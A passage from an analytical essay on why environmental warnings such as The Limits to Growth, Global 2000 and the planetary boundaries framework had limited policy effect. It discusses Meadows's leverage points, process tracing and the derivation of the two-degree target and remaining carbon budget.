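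Six of the eight interviewees had led or worked for environmental organisations. The others were a professor of environmental law and a congressional lawyer. None came from the Reagan White House or from an industry that stood to lose. The researchers advise readers to treat the interviews as informed opinion, because they could not independently verify some of the claims.

This matters most for the study's main claim of success. Gus Speth, who had supervised *Global 2000* under Carter, founded the World Resources Institute in 1982 to turn the report's findings into policy. The institute taught members of Congress and their staff about long-term environmental trends. It also supported the Brundtland Commission, whose 1987 report gave the most widely used definition of sustainable development. Speth said the institute may have been the most important result of *Global 2000* in the United States,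 and that nearly every problem in the report later became the subject of a major international agreement.

Speth was judging his own work, and an agreement that follows a report may have other causes. Richard Frandsen, the congressional lawyer, made the more specific claim that *Global 2000* had informed the congressman who created the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, which aimed to reduce pollution at its source. If he is right, the report had some influence on legislation a decade after Reagan rejected it. The study concludes that both reports had an "unmistakable influence" on how Americans govern the environment, yet failed in their main aim of redirecting the economy.

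### Refusal or neglect?

Frandsen's account is also the strongest evidence against the idea that decision-makers understood *The Limits to Growth* and rejected it. He worked for the House Energy and Commerce Committee from 1977 to 2009 and was its lead staffer for 25 years, but he had never heard of the book until the researchers contacted him. He did know *Global 2000*, which some members of Congress mentioned by name in hearings.

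Opposition from powerful interests explains well why a book is attacked, but attacks tend to make it famous. Denis Hayes, the founder of the Earth Day Network, told the researchers that *The Limits to Growth* had the "advantage of being attacked". The dispute helped keep it in the news for months. Attacks alone therefore don't explain why a senior official on a relevant committee would know nothing about it.

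A defender of the interests explanation could reply that early attacks made the subject embarrassing, so nobody raised it later. Something like this happened to *Global 2000*. William Meadows, a former president of the Wilderness Society, recalled that most politicians dropped sustainable development because they feared comparison with the unpopular Carter. This reply explains Frandsen's case less well, because he started his job when Carter was president and the government was preparing its own global study. But he is only one staffer, and others may have read the book.

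Documents from the time would help to show whether officials refused to act on the warning or neglected it. If they refused, there should be memos that summarise the warning correctly and discuss who would lose from acting on it, perhaps with letters from the industries concerned. If they neglected it, there should be no briefings or replies, even in offices with nothing to lose. The British archives contain evidence of a third possibility, in which officials take a warning seriously but adopt only the parts that suit them. For the United States, interviews more than thirty years later are a poor substitute for such records.

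If threatened interests were the main obstacle, measures that cost industry nothing should have passed more easily than expensive ones. In 1983 Representative Nicholas Mavroules introduced a resolution asking the executive branch to coordinate and improve its projections of population, resources and the environment. It would have cost industry almost nothing, but it didn't become law. Neglect, or Republican dislike of a Carter project, explains this better than the protection of business does. But most proposals in Congress fail, so a single resolution is weak evidence.

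A vote on a specific proposal gives clearer evidence of refusal, as when Swiss voters in 2025 rejected a plan to keep their economy within planetary boundaries. Congress never held such a vote on *The Limits to Growth*, because the book called for a worldwide equilibrium but proposed no bill.

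## The third explanation: no one in particular was told to act

*The Limits to Growth* addressed its warning to humanity, which has no parliament, treasury or courts. Congress therefore had no bill to vote on, and a finance minister could agree with the whole book and still conclude that acting on it was someone else's job.

Deborah Stone's "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) supplied a theory for this explanation. It sorts causal stories into four kinds by whether someone controlled the action and whether they intended the result. An accident is neither controlled nor intended, while deliberate harm is both. In an inadvertent story, people control what they do but don't foresee the result, like the well owners who meant to water their crops and emptied the basin. In a mechanical story, someone intends the result but leaves the action to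 machines or to people who follow orders.

Stone thought people in politics compete to move a problem from one kind of story to another. For example, if an owner keeps pumping after reading the survey of the water table, the neighbours can call the harm deliberate and demand a penalty. Stone saw little political use for explanations with many interacting causes, because they offer no obvious place to intervene.

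The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink similarly found in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) that international campaigns do better when a short, clear chain of causes links a responsible party to the harm. Activists persuaded people that the World Bank was to blame for damage from projects it had funded. They had more trouble blaming the International Monetary Fund for hunger and food riots, because more steps lay between its negotiations with governments and the harm.

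Neither theory implies that a problem without a culprit must stay that way. Nearly everyone causes some carbon dioxide emissions, yet campaigners came to blame particular oil companies. So the explanation concerns something that a warning left out but that its writers, or someone else, could have added. The planetary boundaries framework is a good test case because it defines quantities precisely but includes very little about people.

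### How scientists build a boundary

In 2009 Johan Rockström and 28 other scientists proposed limits for nine processes, including climate change, species loss, freshwater use and the thinning of the ozone layer. The limits were meant to keep the Earth in roughly the state it has had for the last 11,700 years, the period in which people developed farming and cities.

Climate change shows how they built a boundary. They first picked a control variable, a quantity that tracks the process. This was the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which was 280 parts per million (ppm) before industrialisation. They then estimated a zone of uncertainty, the range in which serious danger probably begins. The planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell below about 450 ppm, give or take 100, so the zone ran from 350 to 550. They set the boundary at the cautious end, 350 ppm, when the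 air already contained 387.

Biermann and Kim (2020), in *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*, compare the boundary to a fence that people put up some way back from a cliff. It is therefore not a forecast that something breaks at 351 ppm. How far back the fence should stand depends on how much risk people will accept. The 2009 group acknowledged this, but didn't systematically ask governments or the public for their views.

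Climate change has a second control variable, radiative forcing, which is the extra heating of the planet compared with preindustrial times, in watts per square metre. Its boundary is 1, and its high-risk line, the upper end of the zone, is 1.5. In 2009 the actual value was 1.6, so forcing was already above its zone while carbon dioxide was still in the lower part of its own. An official who wanted to know how urgent the problem was could have got a different answer from each variable.

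### The revisions of 2015 and 2023

In 2015 a second team, with only five of the original authors, lowered the high-risk line for carbon dioxide from 550 to 450 ppm because newer research suggested that the dangers begin at lower concentrations. As a result, the 417 ppm recorded in the 2023 revision is two-thirds of the way through the zone leading up to that line, rather than a third.

In 2009 people had crossed three of the nine planetary boundaries: climate change, species loss and disruption of the nitrogen cycle. By the 2023 revision they had crossed six. *Planetary Boundaries guide humanity's future on Earth* (Rockström, Donges and colleagues, 2024) lists the values from all three versions, which show that each of the three newly crossed boundaries came with a new measure.

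| Process | Measure and limit in 2009 | Measure and limit in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Share of land turned into cropland: 11.7%, limit 15% | Share of original forest still standing: 60%, minimum 75% |
| Freshwater | Water consumed each year: 2,600 km³, limit 4,000 km³ | Share of land with disturbed river flows: 18.2%, limit 10.2% |
| Synthetic chemicals and other novel substances | None | Share released without adequate safety testing: above the limit of zero, exact figure unknown |

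There were scientific reasons for the new measures. A global total for water use, for example, can look safe while rivers in arid regions dry up. Rockström and colleagues also report that every process except ozone depletion has worsened. But the rise from three to six doesn't measure how much damage people did in those fourteen years.

The revisions also made the framework harder to turn into rules. The 2009 land limit applied to cropland, but six years later the scientists were measuring forests instead, so a law based on the original limit would no longer have matched the framework.

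The Planetary Health Check (2026), an annual report from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, adds ocean acidification to the crossed boundaries, bringing the latest count to seven of nine. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that four processes are in the high-risk zone: climate change, damage to the living world, the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, and novel substances. Only ozone and airborne particles remain within their global limits, and the ozone layer's recovery has slowed.

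### What a boundary leaves out

The Planetary Health Check website says "we have to act now", but "we" does not identify who should act. A limit of 350 ppm supplies at most one of the four parts of a policy lever, the quantity, and no person or firm can comply with it because each controls only its own emissions, not the atmospheric concentration.

Kim and Kotzé, in *Planetary Boundaries at the Intersection of Earth System Law, Science, and Governance*, reviewed 80 articles by social scientists and others on how to govern the boundaries. Some criticised the framework because it includes little about what drives environmental change. Kim and Kotzé think this could sideline the question of "who needs to do what and when". The climate boundary, for instance, doesn't specify how to reduce radiative forcing. A government could try to do so by closing coal plants or by reflecting sunlight back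 into space, a controversial idea that could harm some regions more than others.

Some boundaries are easier to turn into instructions than others. Carbon dioxide in the air is a stock, and it was already above its limit when the scientists published, so there was no allowance left to share out. The nitrogen boundary limits a yearly flow. It allows people to take 62 million tonnes a year from the air, mostly to make fertiliser, and in 2023 they took 190 million. The world would have to cut the flow by about two-thirds, and a government could in principle set a quota for each fertiliser plant. But the boundary doesn't determine whether the cut should fall on factories, farmers or people who eat meat, or in which countries.

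Biermann and Kim criticise the framework on related grounds, concluding that "political institutions should follow social activities, not necessarily planetary boundaries". Ozone already had an effective treaty, so a boundary added little. Climate change had a treaty too, and they doubt that another layer of negotiation would break its deadlocks. Many freshwater problems are specific to a river basin, so global regulation could be pointless. They do see value in the framework as an early warning for poorly governed processes, with nitrogen as their main example.

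Their advice fits the view that it matters when no one in particular is told to act. No ministry has authority over the nitrogen cycle, but a ministry of agriculture has authority over farmers, and farming affects the boundaries for nitrogen, phosphorus, land, water and species at once.

Ecologists made a similar complaint about the boundary for species loss. In a 2018 attack that Biermann and Kim quote, Montoya and colleagues called such boundaries "too vague for use by those who manage biodiversity". Rockström and three colleagues replied that the critics had misrepresented the framework, and that scientists often confuse boundaries with tipping points. Their reply addresses the scientific criticism, but a park manager still can't do much with a limit of ten extinctions per million species a year.

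Rockström and colleagues defend leaving people out on principle. They set boundaries on physical and biological grounds alone, without considering human needs or what is feasible. The 2015 team likewise leaves the choice of how societies should develop to politics. This keeps the science separate from political bargaining, but somebody else then has to do the bargaining before anyone is told what to do.

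### The objection from the Global South

Campaign groups submitted a draft UN declaration on planetary boundaries to Rio+20, the 2012 United Nations conference on sustainable development in Rio de Janeiro. Rockström and several scientific networks also pressed for the planetary boundaries framework. Biermann and Kim report that it appeared neither in the conference's final documents nor in the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals that governments adopted in 2015. Supporters had wanted governments to rank the boundaries above other goals, but governments gave hunger, poverty, jobs and economic growth as much weight as the environment.

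Biermann and Kim attribute this less to a missing addressee than to what they see as the framework's lack of legitimacy in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The 2009 group were mostly natural scientists from rich countries and, according to the review, included no scholar from the South. Biermann and Kim warn of a world in which the space for human activity "is decided by professors, not by the people".

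The land boundary shows why a poorer country might object. If the world must keep 75% of its original forest, most of the duty falls on countries that still have forests. Much of Europe cleared its forests centuries ago and grew rich on the farmland. A global percentage leaves out this history, much as World3 left out the gap between rich and poor countries.

On this account, the planetary boundaries were addressed to someone, at least implicitly, who refused them because nobody had given the scientists the right to issue instructions. The two-degree target supports this argument. It resembles a planetary boundary and also came from expert advice in a rich country, but governments adopted it themselves in the Paris Agreement of 2015.

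The legitimacy argument explains the outcome at the UN better than the outcome in rich countries. Few people in Sweden or the Netherlands would reject a limit because professors from Stockholm or Potsdam had proposed it. Yet Biermann and Kim found that even there, uptake consisted mostly of references in strategies and agency reports. Two other plausible obstacles are the lack of a specific instruction and the cost to voters and industries.

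Rockström and others have since tried to deal with both problems through the Earth Commission, a group of scientists who set targets for the Earth system. Others are meant to turn these into voluntary targets for cities and companies. About a third of the Commission's original members worked in developing countries. But it has no UN mandate, and Biermann and Kim doubt that it will persuade governments in the South, which already have a vote in the conferences that set targets under environmental treaties.

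The Commission's scientists have also defined limits that account for harm to people as well as to the Earth system. For climate change, the "safe" limit is 1.5°C of warming and the "just" limit is 1°C. Warming reached 1.48°C in 2023, past the just limit and almost at the safe one. These limits give more weight to the interests of vulnerable people than 350 ppm did, but they still don't specify which countries should cut their emissions or by how much, which is what poorer countries objected to.

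If the main obstacle was that no one in particular was told to act, the targets for cities and companies should lead to cuts even without a UN mandate. If it was a lack of legitimacy, a more precise instruction from the same kind of body could meet more resistance. A small case from western China gives a hint. Researchers worked out a "safe operating space" for a dry region there, using only the limits that local people could manage. Local officials apparently liked the study but didn't build it into policy. They had the authority to act and limits set for their region, so the global scale of the original framework can't have been the only obstacle.

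### Does being cited amount to being used?

By October 2019 the 2009 paper had appeared in 66 policy documents and the 2015 update in 31, according to Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research. Together with a companion article, the two papers had more than 7,000 academic citations. Many of the policy documents came from bodies such as the World Health Organization, the UN Environment Programme and the World Bank, which mostly publish reports and advice.

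Rockström and colleagues give a much more positive account. They report that three articles on planetary boundaries, or informed by them, are among the ten scientific papers that global policy documents cite most. They also list governments, cities and companies that have taken up the idea, including Unilever, H&M, L'Oréal and the consultancy McKinsey. They are assessing their own work, but the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. A paper can rank high with few citations if policy documents rarely cite any single paper often.

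The accounts do conflict over whether the planetary boundaries influenced the Sustainable Development Goals. Rockström and colleagues say that the boundaries informed the goals through a UN panel, whose work overlapped with a scientific meeting in Stockholm in 2011. They think this contact probably helped bring environmental targets into the goals. Biermann and Kim answer that the goals, which balance people and planet, are the opposite of what the framework's supporters wanted. The contact was real, but governments had already signed treaties on climate and biodiversity in 1992, so both subjects would probably have been among the goals anyway.

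Some other claims of influence rest on resemblance. Rockström and colleagues say that the global target of conserving 30% of land and sea translates the land boundary into policy. But that boundary is set at 75% of the original forest and doesn't include the sea. The two may share a purpose, but there is no sign in the numbers that one came from the other.

The strongest evidence that policymakers have used the planetary boundaries is in European law. Rockström and colleagues describe the boundaries as the basis of legally binding EU action plans. The European Parliament and Council's *General Union Environment Action Programme to 2030* (2022), the eighth in a series that began in 1973, is a binding decision that uses the phrase in its long-term objective, which is that by 2050 at the latest people "live well, within the planetary boundaries".

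Unlike 350 ppm, this objective has an authority behind it. The programme also names addressees, but the list covers almost everyone, including the Commission, member states, local authorities and "stakeholders, as appropriate". It sets up a monitoring framework and requires an evaluation in 2029. The objective gives no figure for nitrogen, water, land or any other boundary. The preamble states that the knowledge base on planetary boundaries needs further development, and that the programme exceptionally defines no actions for the period up to 2025 because the European Green Deal, the Commission's plan for a climate-neutral economy, already listed them.

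On greenhouse gases, by contrast, the same programme refers to the European Climate Law of 2021, which requires the EU to reach climate neutrality by 2050 and meet an emissions target for 2030. That law would bind member states in the same way without the phrase about planetary boundaries.

The previous programme, which ran until 2020, was titled "Living well, within the limits of our planet". In its evaluation, the Commission credited the programme with faster and better-coordinated environmental policy, but found too little progress on protecting nature. Spending on environmental protection had stayed at about 2% of GDP for many years, though spending is an imperfect measure because a strict regulation may cost the treasury almost nothing. Still, the record looks more like conceptual than instrumental use, and some of it may be symbolic.

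The framework doesn't say who must act, which may help explain why so many people cite it. Biermann and Kim note that it is used both by critics of economic growth and by scholars who want to make big corporations greener. Both groups can agree that the world has crossed seven boundaries, because agreeing doesn't require either group to give anything up. A version that assigned each company its share of the nitrogen cut would probably have less corporate support, but it would give Europe's 2029 evaluation something definite to check.

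## The fourth explanation: such work changes goals, not single policies

People who hold the fourth explanation judge systems-science work by its effect on a society's goals, not by the rules it produced. For example, they don't see it as a defect that the EU's objective of living well within the planetary boundaries sets no quota for any fertiliser plant.

Donella Meadows, the book's lead author, made the best case for this view in her 1999 essay "Leverage Points". She listed twelve places to intervene in a system and ranked them by how much a small change at each could alter the system's behaviour. She put numbers such as taxes and subsidies last, and put goals and paradigms, the shared beliefs from which goals arise, near the top.

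### Twelve places to intervene

In *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, Abson, Fischer and colleagues (2016) later sorted the twelve places into four groups of three. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, applying each to an overfished bay.

| Rank | Place to intervene | Group | In the bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers, such as taxes, subsidies and standards | Parameters | Cut the catch quota |
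| 11 | Buffers | Parameters | Keep more fish in reserve |
| 10 | Physical structure | Parameters | Restore spawning grounds |
| 9 | Delays | Feedbacks | Count the fish more often |
| 8 | Balancing feedback loops | Feedbacks | Tie the quota to the latest count |
| 7 | Reinforcing feedback loops | Feedbacks | Stop profits from paying for more boats |
| 6 | Information flows | Design | Publish each boat's catch |
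| 5 | Rules | Design | Require a permit to fish |
| 4 | Power to change the system's structure | Design | Let fishing communities write and revise the rules |
| 3 | Goals | Intent | Aim for a lasting fishery instead of the largest catch this year |
| 2 | Paradigms | Intent | See the bay as a living community, not a store of food |
| 1 | Power to transcend paradigms | Intent | Recognise that each of these views is partial |

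A made-up example shows the reasoning behind this order. Suppose a bay can support at most 1,000 tonnes of fish, and a stock of *S* tonnes grows each year by 0.4 × *S* × (1 − *S*/1,000) tonnes. Overfishing has cut the stock to 250 tonnes, which grows by 75 tonnes in a year, but the fleet takes its full quota of 80. The stock shrinks by only 5 tonnes in the first year. But a smaller stock produces fewer young fish, so the decline speeds up, and the bay is empty within 13 years.

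The weakest kind of intervention changes a number, such as a quota. With a quota of 70 tonnes, the stock recovers and levels off at about 774 tonnes. But if disease first cuts the stock to 200 tonnes, growth falls to 64 tonnes, less than the quota, and the same quota empties the bay.

Delays can also make a quota fail. If the ministry counts the fish only every three years, the stock has dropped to 232 tonnes by the next count and grows by just 71. Officials still relying on the old figure of 250 could set a quota of 74, believing it was safe, and lose the fishery.

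A balancing loop protects the fish better. Suppose the ministry sets the quota at 25% of the latest count. The fleet can take 62.5 tonnes in the first year, and the stock and the catch then rise together until the stock settles at 375 tonnes and the catch at 94. If disease reduces the stock, the quota falls with it and the fish recover.

But someone has to choose the 25%. If the ministry's goal is the largest catch this year, it can raise the share to 45%, which is more than the fish can ever replace, and the bay empties under the same rule. If the goal is the largest catch that can last, the ministry will choose 20%, which eventually leaves 500 tonnes in the water and yields 100 a year. People who value a living bay for its own sake have a different paradigm and therefore a different goal, so they might prefer 10%, which leaves 750 tonnes and yields 75 a year.

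The top place on Meadows's list has no counterpart in this arithmetic. It is the ability to see that no paradigm is the final truth, which leaves a person free to change paradigms.

### What a policy lever might discard

If Meadows was right, turning a diagnosis into a cap or a price may discard its main point. *The Limits to Growth* questioned whether industry should keep growing at all. A limit on one pollutant doesn't address that question, and an economy can stay within that limit while growing until it reaches another.

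The effect of changing a number can also disappear when the goal stays the same. *Leverage points for sustainability transformation* (Dorninger, Abson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the rebound effect, in which efficiency makes an activity cheaper and people do more of it. Suppose new engines cut the fuel a boat burns per trip by 20%. If cheaper trips lead the fleet to make 25% more of them, it burns as much fuel as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and probably catches more fish.

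Supporters of the ranking apply the same reasoning to policy in general. *Earth stewardship* argues that societies have made limited progress towards sustainability partly because of a focus on specific policies, which are easier to enforce but unlikely to change the whole system. *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability* contrasts a parameter, the share of land under protection, with the rights of other species to persist and with respect for nature as a goal. It still calls the protected share crucial.

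The bay example shows that numbers can be crucial. With the same ministry, rules and boats, the stock collapses under a quota of 80 tonnes but recovers under one of 70. Meadows allowed for such cases. She thought a number gains leverage when it enters a range that triggers something higher on her list. But many environmental problems depend in practice on whether a number is on the safe or dangerous side of such a threshold.

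Her categories also overlap. She ranked taxes lowest, but she also listed pollution taxes among the ways to strengthen balancing loops, which rank four places higher. This makes sense if raising an existing tax changes a number, whereas introducing one creates a new loop. A permit backed by inspections and penalties changes the rules, which rank higher still. So a policy lever isn't shallow just because it contains a number, though it may leave out the argument about goals.

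### Studies that use the ranking

Meadows guessed that as much as 99% of people's attention goes to numbers. Dorninger and colleagues examined a similar question about research. They searched two databases for empirical studies of interventions meant to make food or energy systems more sustainable, and narrowed 1,906 papers to 301, with 129 on food and 172 on energy. They then classified each intervention by the four groups, allowing more than one group per paper.

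Parameters made up 41% of the classifications, feedbacks 17%, design 37% and intent 5%. This supports the claim that researchers neglect goals and paradigms, but not the claim that they study almost nothing except parameters. The design figure needs some caution because the largest part of it was calls for more knowledge, which the reviewers regard as a natural bias of scientists. Fewer studies proposed changing the rules or who holds power.

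The review measures what researchers study and doesn't test which interventions work. In the sample, lower emissions came mostly from interventions on parameters, but this is weak evidence against Meadows because the reviewers counted proposed results together with observed ones. They also call research on parameters indispensable and point out that a change in values doesn't always improve the environment.

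The idea has reached IPBES, the UN-backed panel that advises governments on biodiversity. IPBES defines transformative change as a "fundamental, system-wide reorganization" that extends to paradigms, goals and values (quoted in Arponen and Salomaa, 2023, *Transformative potential of conservation actions*). For the panel's global assessment, Chan, Boyd and colleagues (2020, *Levers and leverage points for pathways to sustainability*) used expert deliberation and a review of scenarios to identify eight leverage points, including total consumption and people's visions of a good life. They also identified five "levers" for acting on those points, including incentives and environmental law.

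An important difference from Meadows is that Chan and colleagues describe the points and levers as "non-substitutable", each enabling the others. If so, it makes little sense to skip the weak places and push only on the strong ones. Their list builds on one that governments had approved in the assessment's summary. A systems idea thus entered official language, although approving a summary does not commit a government to any specific action.

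More recent studies often use depth as a measure of success. In *Enhancing the transformative potential of sustainability innovations*, Dabard, Mann and Martín-López (2025) surveyed 129 local projects in two nature reserves, one north of Berlin and one south of Paris, to find out which conditions favour transformative projects over incremental ones. They analysed conditions separately from outcomes, but their outcome score included whether a project addressed shallow or deep leverage points. The study can therefore help explain where ambitious projects arise, but not whether deep interventions achieve more. *Transformative potential of digital systems for promoting human-wildlife coexistence* goes further and turns the four groups into a metric called "Systemic Depth".

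### Why the ranking remains untested

Meadows drew the ranking from long experience with models, not from an experiment. She wrote the first version on a flip chart during a meeting about world trade, and later called the list tentative and said every item had exceptions. Given her experience, the order may well be right, but other researchers have often treated it as established.

Some of the apparent support is expert opinion. In *Can systems thinking help identify leverage points for scaling up sustainable food*, specialists in organic farming built a mental model in which short-term economic thinking was the most influential factor. The paper presents this as support for Meadows. The model shows that the specialists share her view of what matters, but nobody tested that view by changing the economic thinking and observing what happened to the farms.

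Definitions also cause problems. *Systems approaches in public health* interprets the low places as ways of maintaining a system and the high ones as ways of restructuring it, so on that reading a high place brings deeper change by definition. Meadows's view of goals raises a similar problem. She thought people should infer a system's goal from its behaviour, since officials may say one thing and do another. That is sensible, but if the evidence for a new goal is new behaviour, the goal can't also explain that behaviour.

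Researchers also disagree about what belongs at the top of the ranking. *Goal alignment and unintended consequences of accountable care*, which applied it to Oregon's public health insurance, found nothing at the level of transcending paradigms. It took that level to mean rebuilding American healthcare from the ground up, rather than recognising that every paradigm is partial.

A fair test would measure the result separately from the depth of the intervention. For example, researchers could track many fisheries, comparing those where the ministry cut quotas but kept its stated purpose with those where it rewrote the purpose but left existing quotas alone. Biologists would count the fish without knowing which change had been made. If the stocks recovered mainly where the quotas changed, Meadows's ranking would be wrong for fisheries, at least over the period of the study.

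The deeper places also often have no single actor who can change them. *Process evaluation of a participatory systems approach to promote health and well-being* describes a project in vocational schools whose participants chose actions where they thought they could achieve most. Their ideas mostly concerned structures and events, and few concerned goals or beliefs. The study recommends involving leaders who have a mandate to work on those. According to *Towards a collaborative interdisciplinary systems approach to urban food system transformation*, deep interventions often need several actors to coordinate and may meet resistance from established interests. So even if the deeper places are as powerful as Meadows thought, the second and third explanations still apply to them.

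Goals are easier to address than paradigms. No institution can amend a belief, such as the idea that the sea is a store of food, in the way it can amend a law. But a parliament can change a fisheries law to make lasting fish stocks its purpose, and a court or an auditor can then check whether the ministry pursued that purpose.

### Claims of slow influence

The Club of Rome's *How to change the paradigm* (2023), an article by the makers of a podcast about *The Limits to Growth*, describes an early success. Elliot Richardson, who ran health and education policy under Nixon, called the book "too thoughtful, too thorough" to dismiss and commissioned his own investigation. By the time it was complete, attacks had damaged the book's reputation and Richardson had resigned over Watergate. The book seems to have changed how one powerful man saw the problem, but that influence on the government ended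 when he left.

The same article reports that by 1992 Meadows thought the world lacked an alternative vision, not evidence. It describes newer movements such as wellbeing economics, doughnut economics and Earth4All as encouraging. Earth4All is the Club's own initiative, so it shows that the Club has persisted but not that anyone else has changed their mind. The article also acknowledges that most leaders still seek more growth.

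If *The Limits to Growth* acted on goals, its main target was the goal of growth, and its own sympathisers concede that this goal has survived for half a century. This is a serious problem for the fourth explanation, which must then explain why the goal didn't change. The obvious candidates are doubts about the models, opposition from people who would lose, and the lack of anyone in particular to act. A defender can still argue that the book changed lesser goals, or that the main change is under way, but both claims need evidence of how the book had that influence.

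### How process tracing could find it

Political scientists test claims of this kind with process tracing. They list the steps by which a book could have led to a decision and look for evidence that each one happened. For *The Limits to Growth* to have changed a finance ministry's goals, officials would have had to encounter its argument, begin to describe the economy differently, change how they judged projects, and then turn down a project they would once have approved.

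The evidence for these steps varies in strength. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera used the term "hoop test" for a test that a true claim should almost always pass, so failing it damages the claim. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very surprising unless the claim were true.

Suppose a historian thinks there is a 20% chance that the book changed the ministry's goals. The hoop test is whether the new way of describing the economy appears in ministry papers only after officials encountered the book. Suppose the claim has a 90% chance of passing this test if it is true and a 50% chance if it is false. Passing would then raise the historian's estimate from 20% to 31%, and failing would lower it to about 5%.

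Suppose the historian looks instead for a smoking gun, such as a memo that rejects a profitable project because of the book's argument. The chance of finding one is 30% if the claim is true and 2% if it is false. Finding it would raise the probability of the claim from 20% to 79%, but failing to find it would lower the probability only to 15%. The absence of a decisive document is therefore weak evidence against slow influence, and critics should look for hoop tests instead.

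Each step could have other causes. The 1973 oil crisis also made officials worry about resources, so a memo about scarcity is weak evidence of the book's influence. Better evidence would be a memo with an idea that officials were unlikely to get from the oil crisis, such as the book's finding that doubling the world's resources leads to a collapse from pollution. Historians could also compare ministries in countries that depended equally on imported oil but received the book very differently.

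West Germany's parties pass the early steps because they adopted the language of "qualitative growth". But they never accepted a deliberate end to growth, so politicians seem to have changed how they described the goal much more than they changed the goal itself.

*Global 2000* is a more promising case to trace, because a congressional lawyer linked it to the Pollution Prevention Act. The drafts and letters of the act's sponsor could confirm or undermine the lawyer's account. If they confirmed it, the report would have influenced policy through a specific law.

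It would count against a claim of conceptual influence if officials used the new ideas before they encountered the work, or if offices that never encountered it changed just as much at the same time. It would also count against the claim if officials adopted the language but kept making the same choices whenever growth and the environment conflicted. Anyone defending the claim should say in advance how long those choices may take to change. The lag was about eight years for DARE and ten for the Pollution Prevention Act, so a deadline of fifteen or twenty years would be generous.

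The EU's objective dates from 2022, so the 2029 evaluation will be an early check. Evaluators could look for projects that existing climate and nature law would have allowed but that officials rejected or redesigned because of a planetary boundary. Finding none would be evidence against the claim that the framework had changed the EU's goals, though seven years may be too short to settle the question.

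## Does a limit that can be divided bring action? The two-degree target and carbon budgets

The two-degree limit on global warming is the main test of the third explanation, that warnings fail because no one in particular has to act. Scientists have converted the limit into a carbon budget, a total of remaining emissions that can be divided among countries. If the explanation is right, countries that accept a definite limit of their own should cut their emissions more than they otherwise would.

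### From a rule of thumb to a treaty

Nordhaus, the economist who attacked the world models, was among the first to suggest the two-degree figure. In "Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?" (1975), a working paper for a research institute near Vienna, he observed that warming of more than two or three degrees would take the climate outside its range over the past several hundred thousand years. He had no good estimate of the harm this would do and admitted that basing a standard on the climate's past range was unsatisfactory.

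In 1992 governments signed a UN treaty to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but didn't define "dangerous". The German government's Advisory Council on Global Change proposed a definition in 1995, shortly before the treaty's first conference. Its "tolerable windows" method was to decide which outcomes nobody should accept and then work backwards to the emissions that would avoid them. The council estimated that the Earth's average temperature had ranged from 10.4°C in the last ice age to 16.1°C in the warm period before it. It widened this range by half a degree at each end, which put the upper limit at 16.6°C, about two degrees above the preindustrial average.

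The half degree was a judgement, and adding a full degree would have made the limit 2.5°C. The council also assumed that societies could bear climate costs of up to 5% of world output, and from this it derived a maximum warming rate of 0.2°C per decade. That second limit is now largely forgotten, and the world has exceeded it. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people warmed the planet by 0.27°C per decade between 2016 and 2025.

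The EU's environment ministers made the two-degree limit an official position in June 1996, without a reliable account of what meeting it would require. They added that carbon dioxide concentrations below 550 parts per million should guide policy. But scientists' best estimate at the time was that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 2.5°C, so 550 parts per million would eventually have caused about 2.4°C.

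At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, a group of leaders wrote the two-degree limit into an accord, which the full conference took note of but did not adopt. Governments formally adopted the limit in Cancún a year later. In Paris in 2015 they agreed to keep warming "well below" 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C (quoted in Gulf News, *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline*, 2026). Small island states had pressed for the lower figure because they expected two degrees of warming to submerge much of their land. Poorer countries therefore helped to tighten this limit, although they had kept the planetary boundaries out of UN texts.

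The Paris Agreement has no penalty for a country whose emissions are too high, so in Crawford and Ostrom's terms governments turned a judgement by advisers into a norm but not a rule.

### Why the total matters more than the timing

In Nordhaus's small 1992 model, the atmosphere, much like the groundwater basin, had a yearly rate of use that was safe forever. Later research found that warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. If so, almost any steady rate of emissions keeps warming the planet, so the sustainable rate is close to zero.

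Each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted adds about the same warming because two effects nearly cancel. Each addition to the air traps less heat than the one before, because the gas absorbs only certain wavelengths and less of that radiation is left to absorb. A rise from 280 to 380 parts per million traps about 30% more heat than a rise from 380 to 480. But oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of each additional tonne, so more of it stays in the air.

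The timing of emissions matters little for a similar reason. After people stop emitting, the ocean keeps absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the surface. It also absorbs less and less heat, which warms the surface. In most models these two effects roughly balance, so the temperature stays close to where it was when emissions stopped.

### Calculating the remaining budget

Forster and colleagues estimate the remaining carbon budget with a method that amounts to this formula:

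B = (L − W − N − Z) / R − F − E

where L is the temperature limit, W is the warming people have already caused, averaged over the latest decade, and N is the future warming from everything other than carbon dioxide, such as methane. Z is any warming from past carbon dioxide that would appear after emissions stop, with a central estimate of zero. R is the warming per tonne. F allows for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost, and E is what people emitted between the middle of the decade and the date when the budget starts.

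For 1.5°C, the published inputs are 1.24°C for W, 0.10°C for N, and 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes for R. That leaves 0.16°C of further warming, or about 356 billion tonnes. Subtracting 7 billion for feedbacks and 213 billion for emissions since the middle of the decade leaves 136 billion. Forster and colleagues give 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, presumably because they used unrounded inputs. This is a little more than three years of emissions.

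The carbon budget is very sensitive to its inputs. A change of 0.01°C in estimated past warming moves it by 22 billion tonnes, about half a year of emissions. In Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), the estimate stayed at 130 billion tonnes even though people emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, because scientists had found less warming than they expected. Depending on how successfully the other gases are cut, the budget can shift by another 200 billion tonnes in either direction, more than the whole 1.5°C budget.

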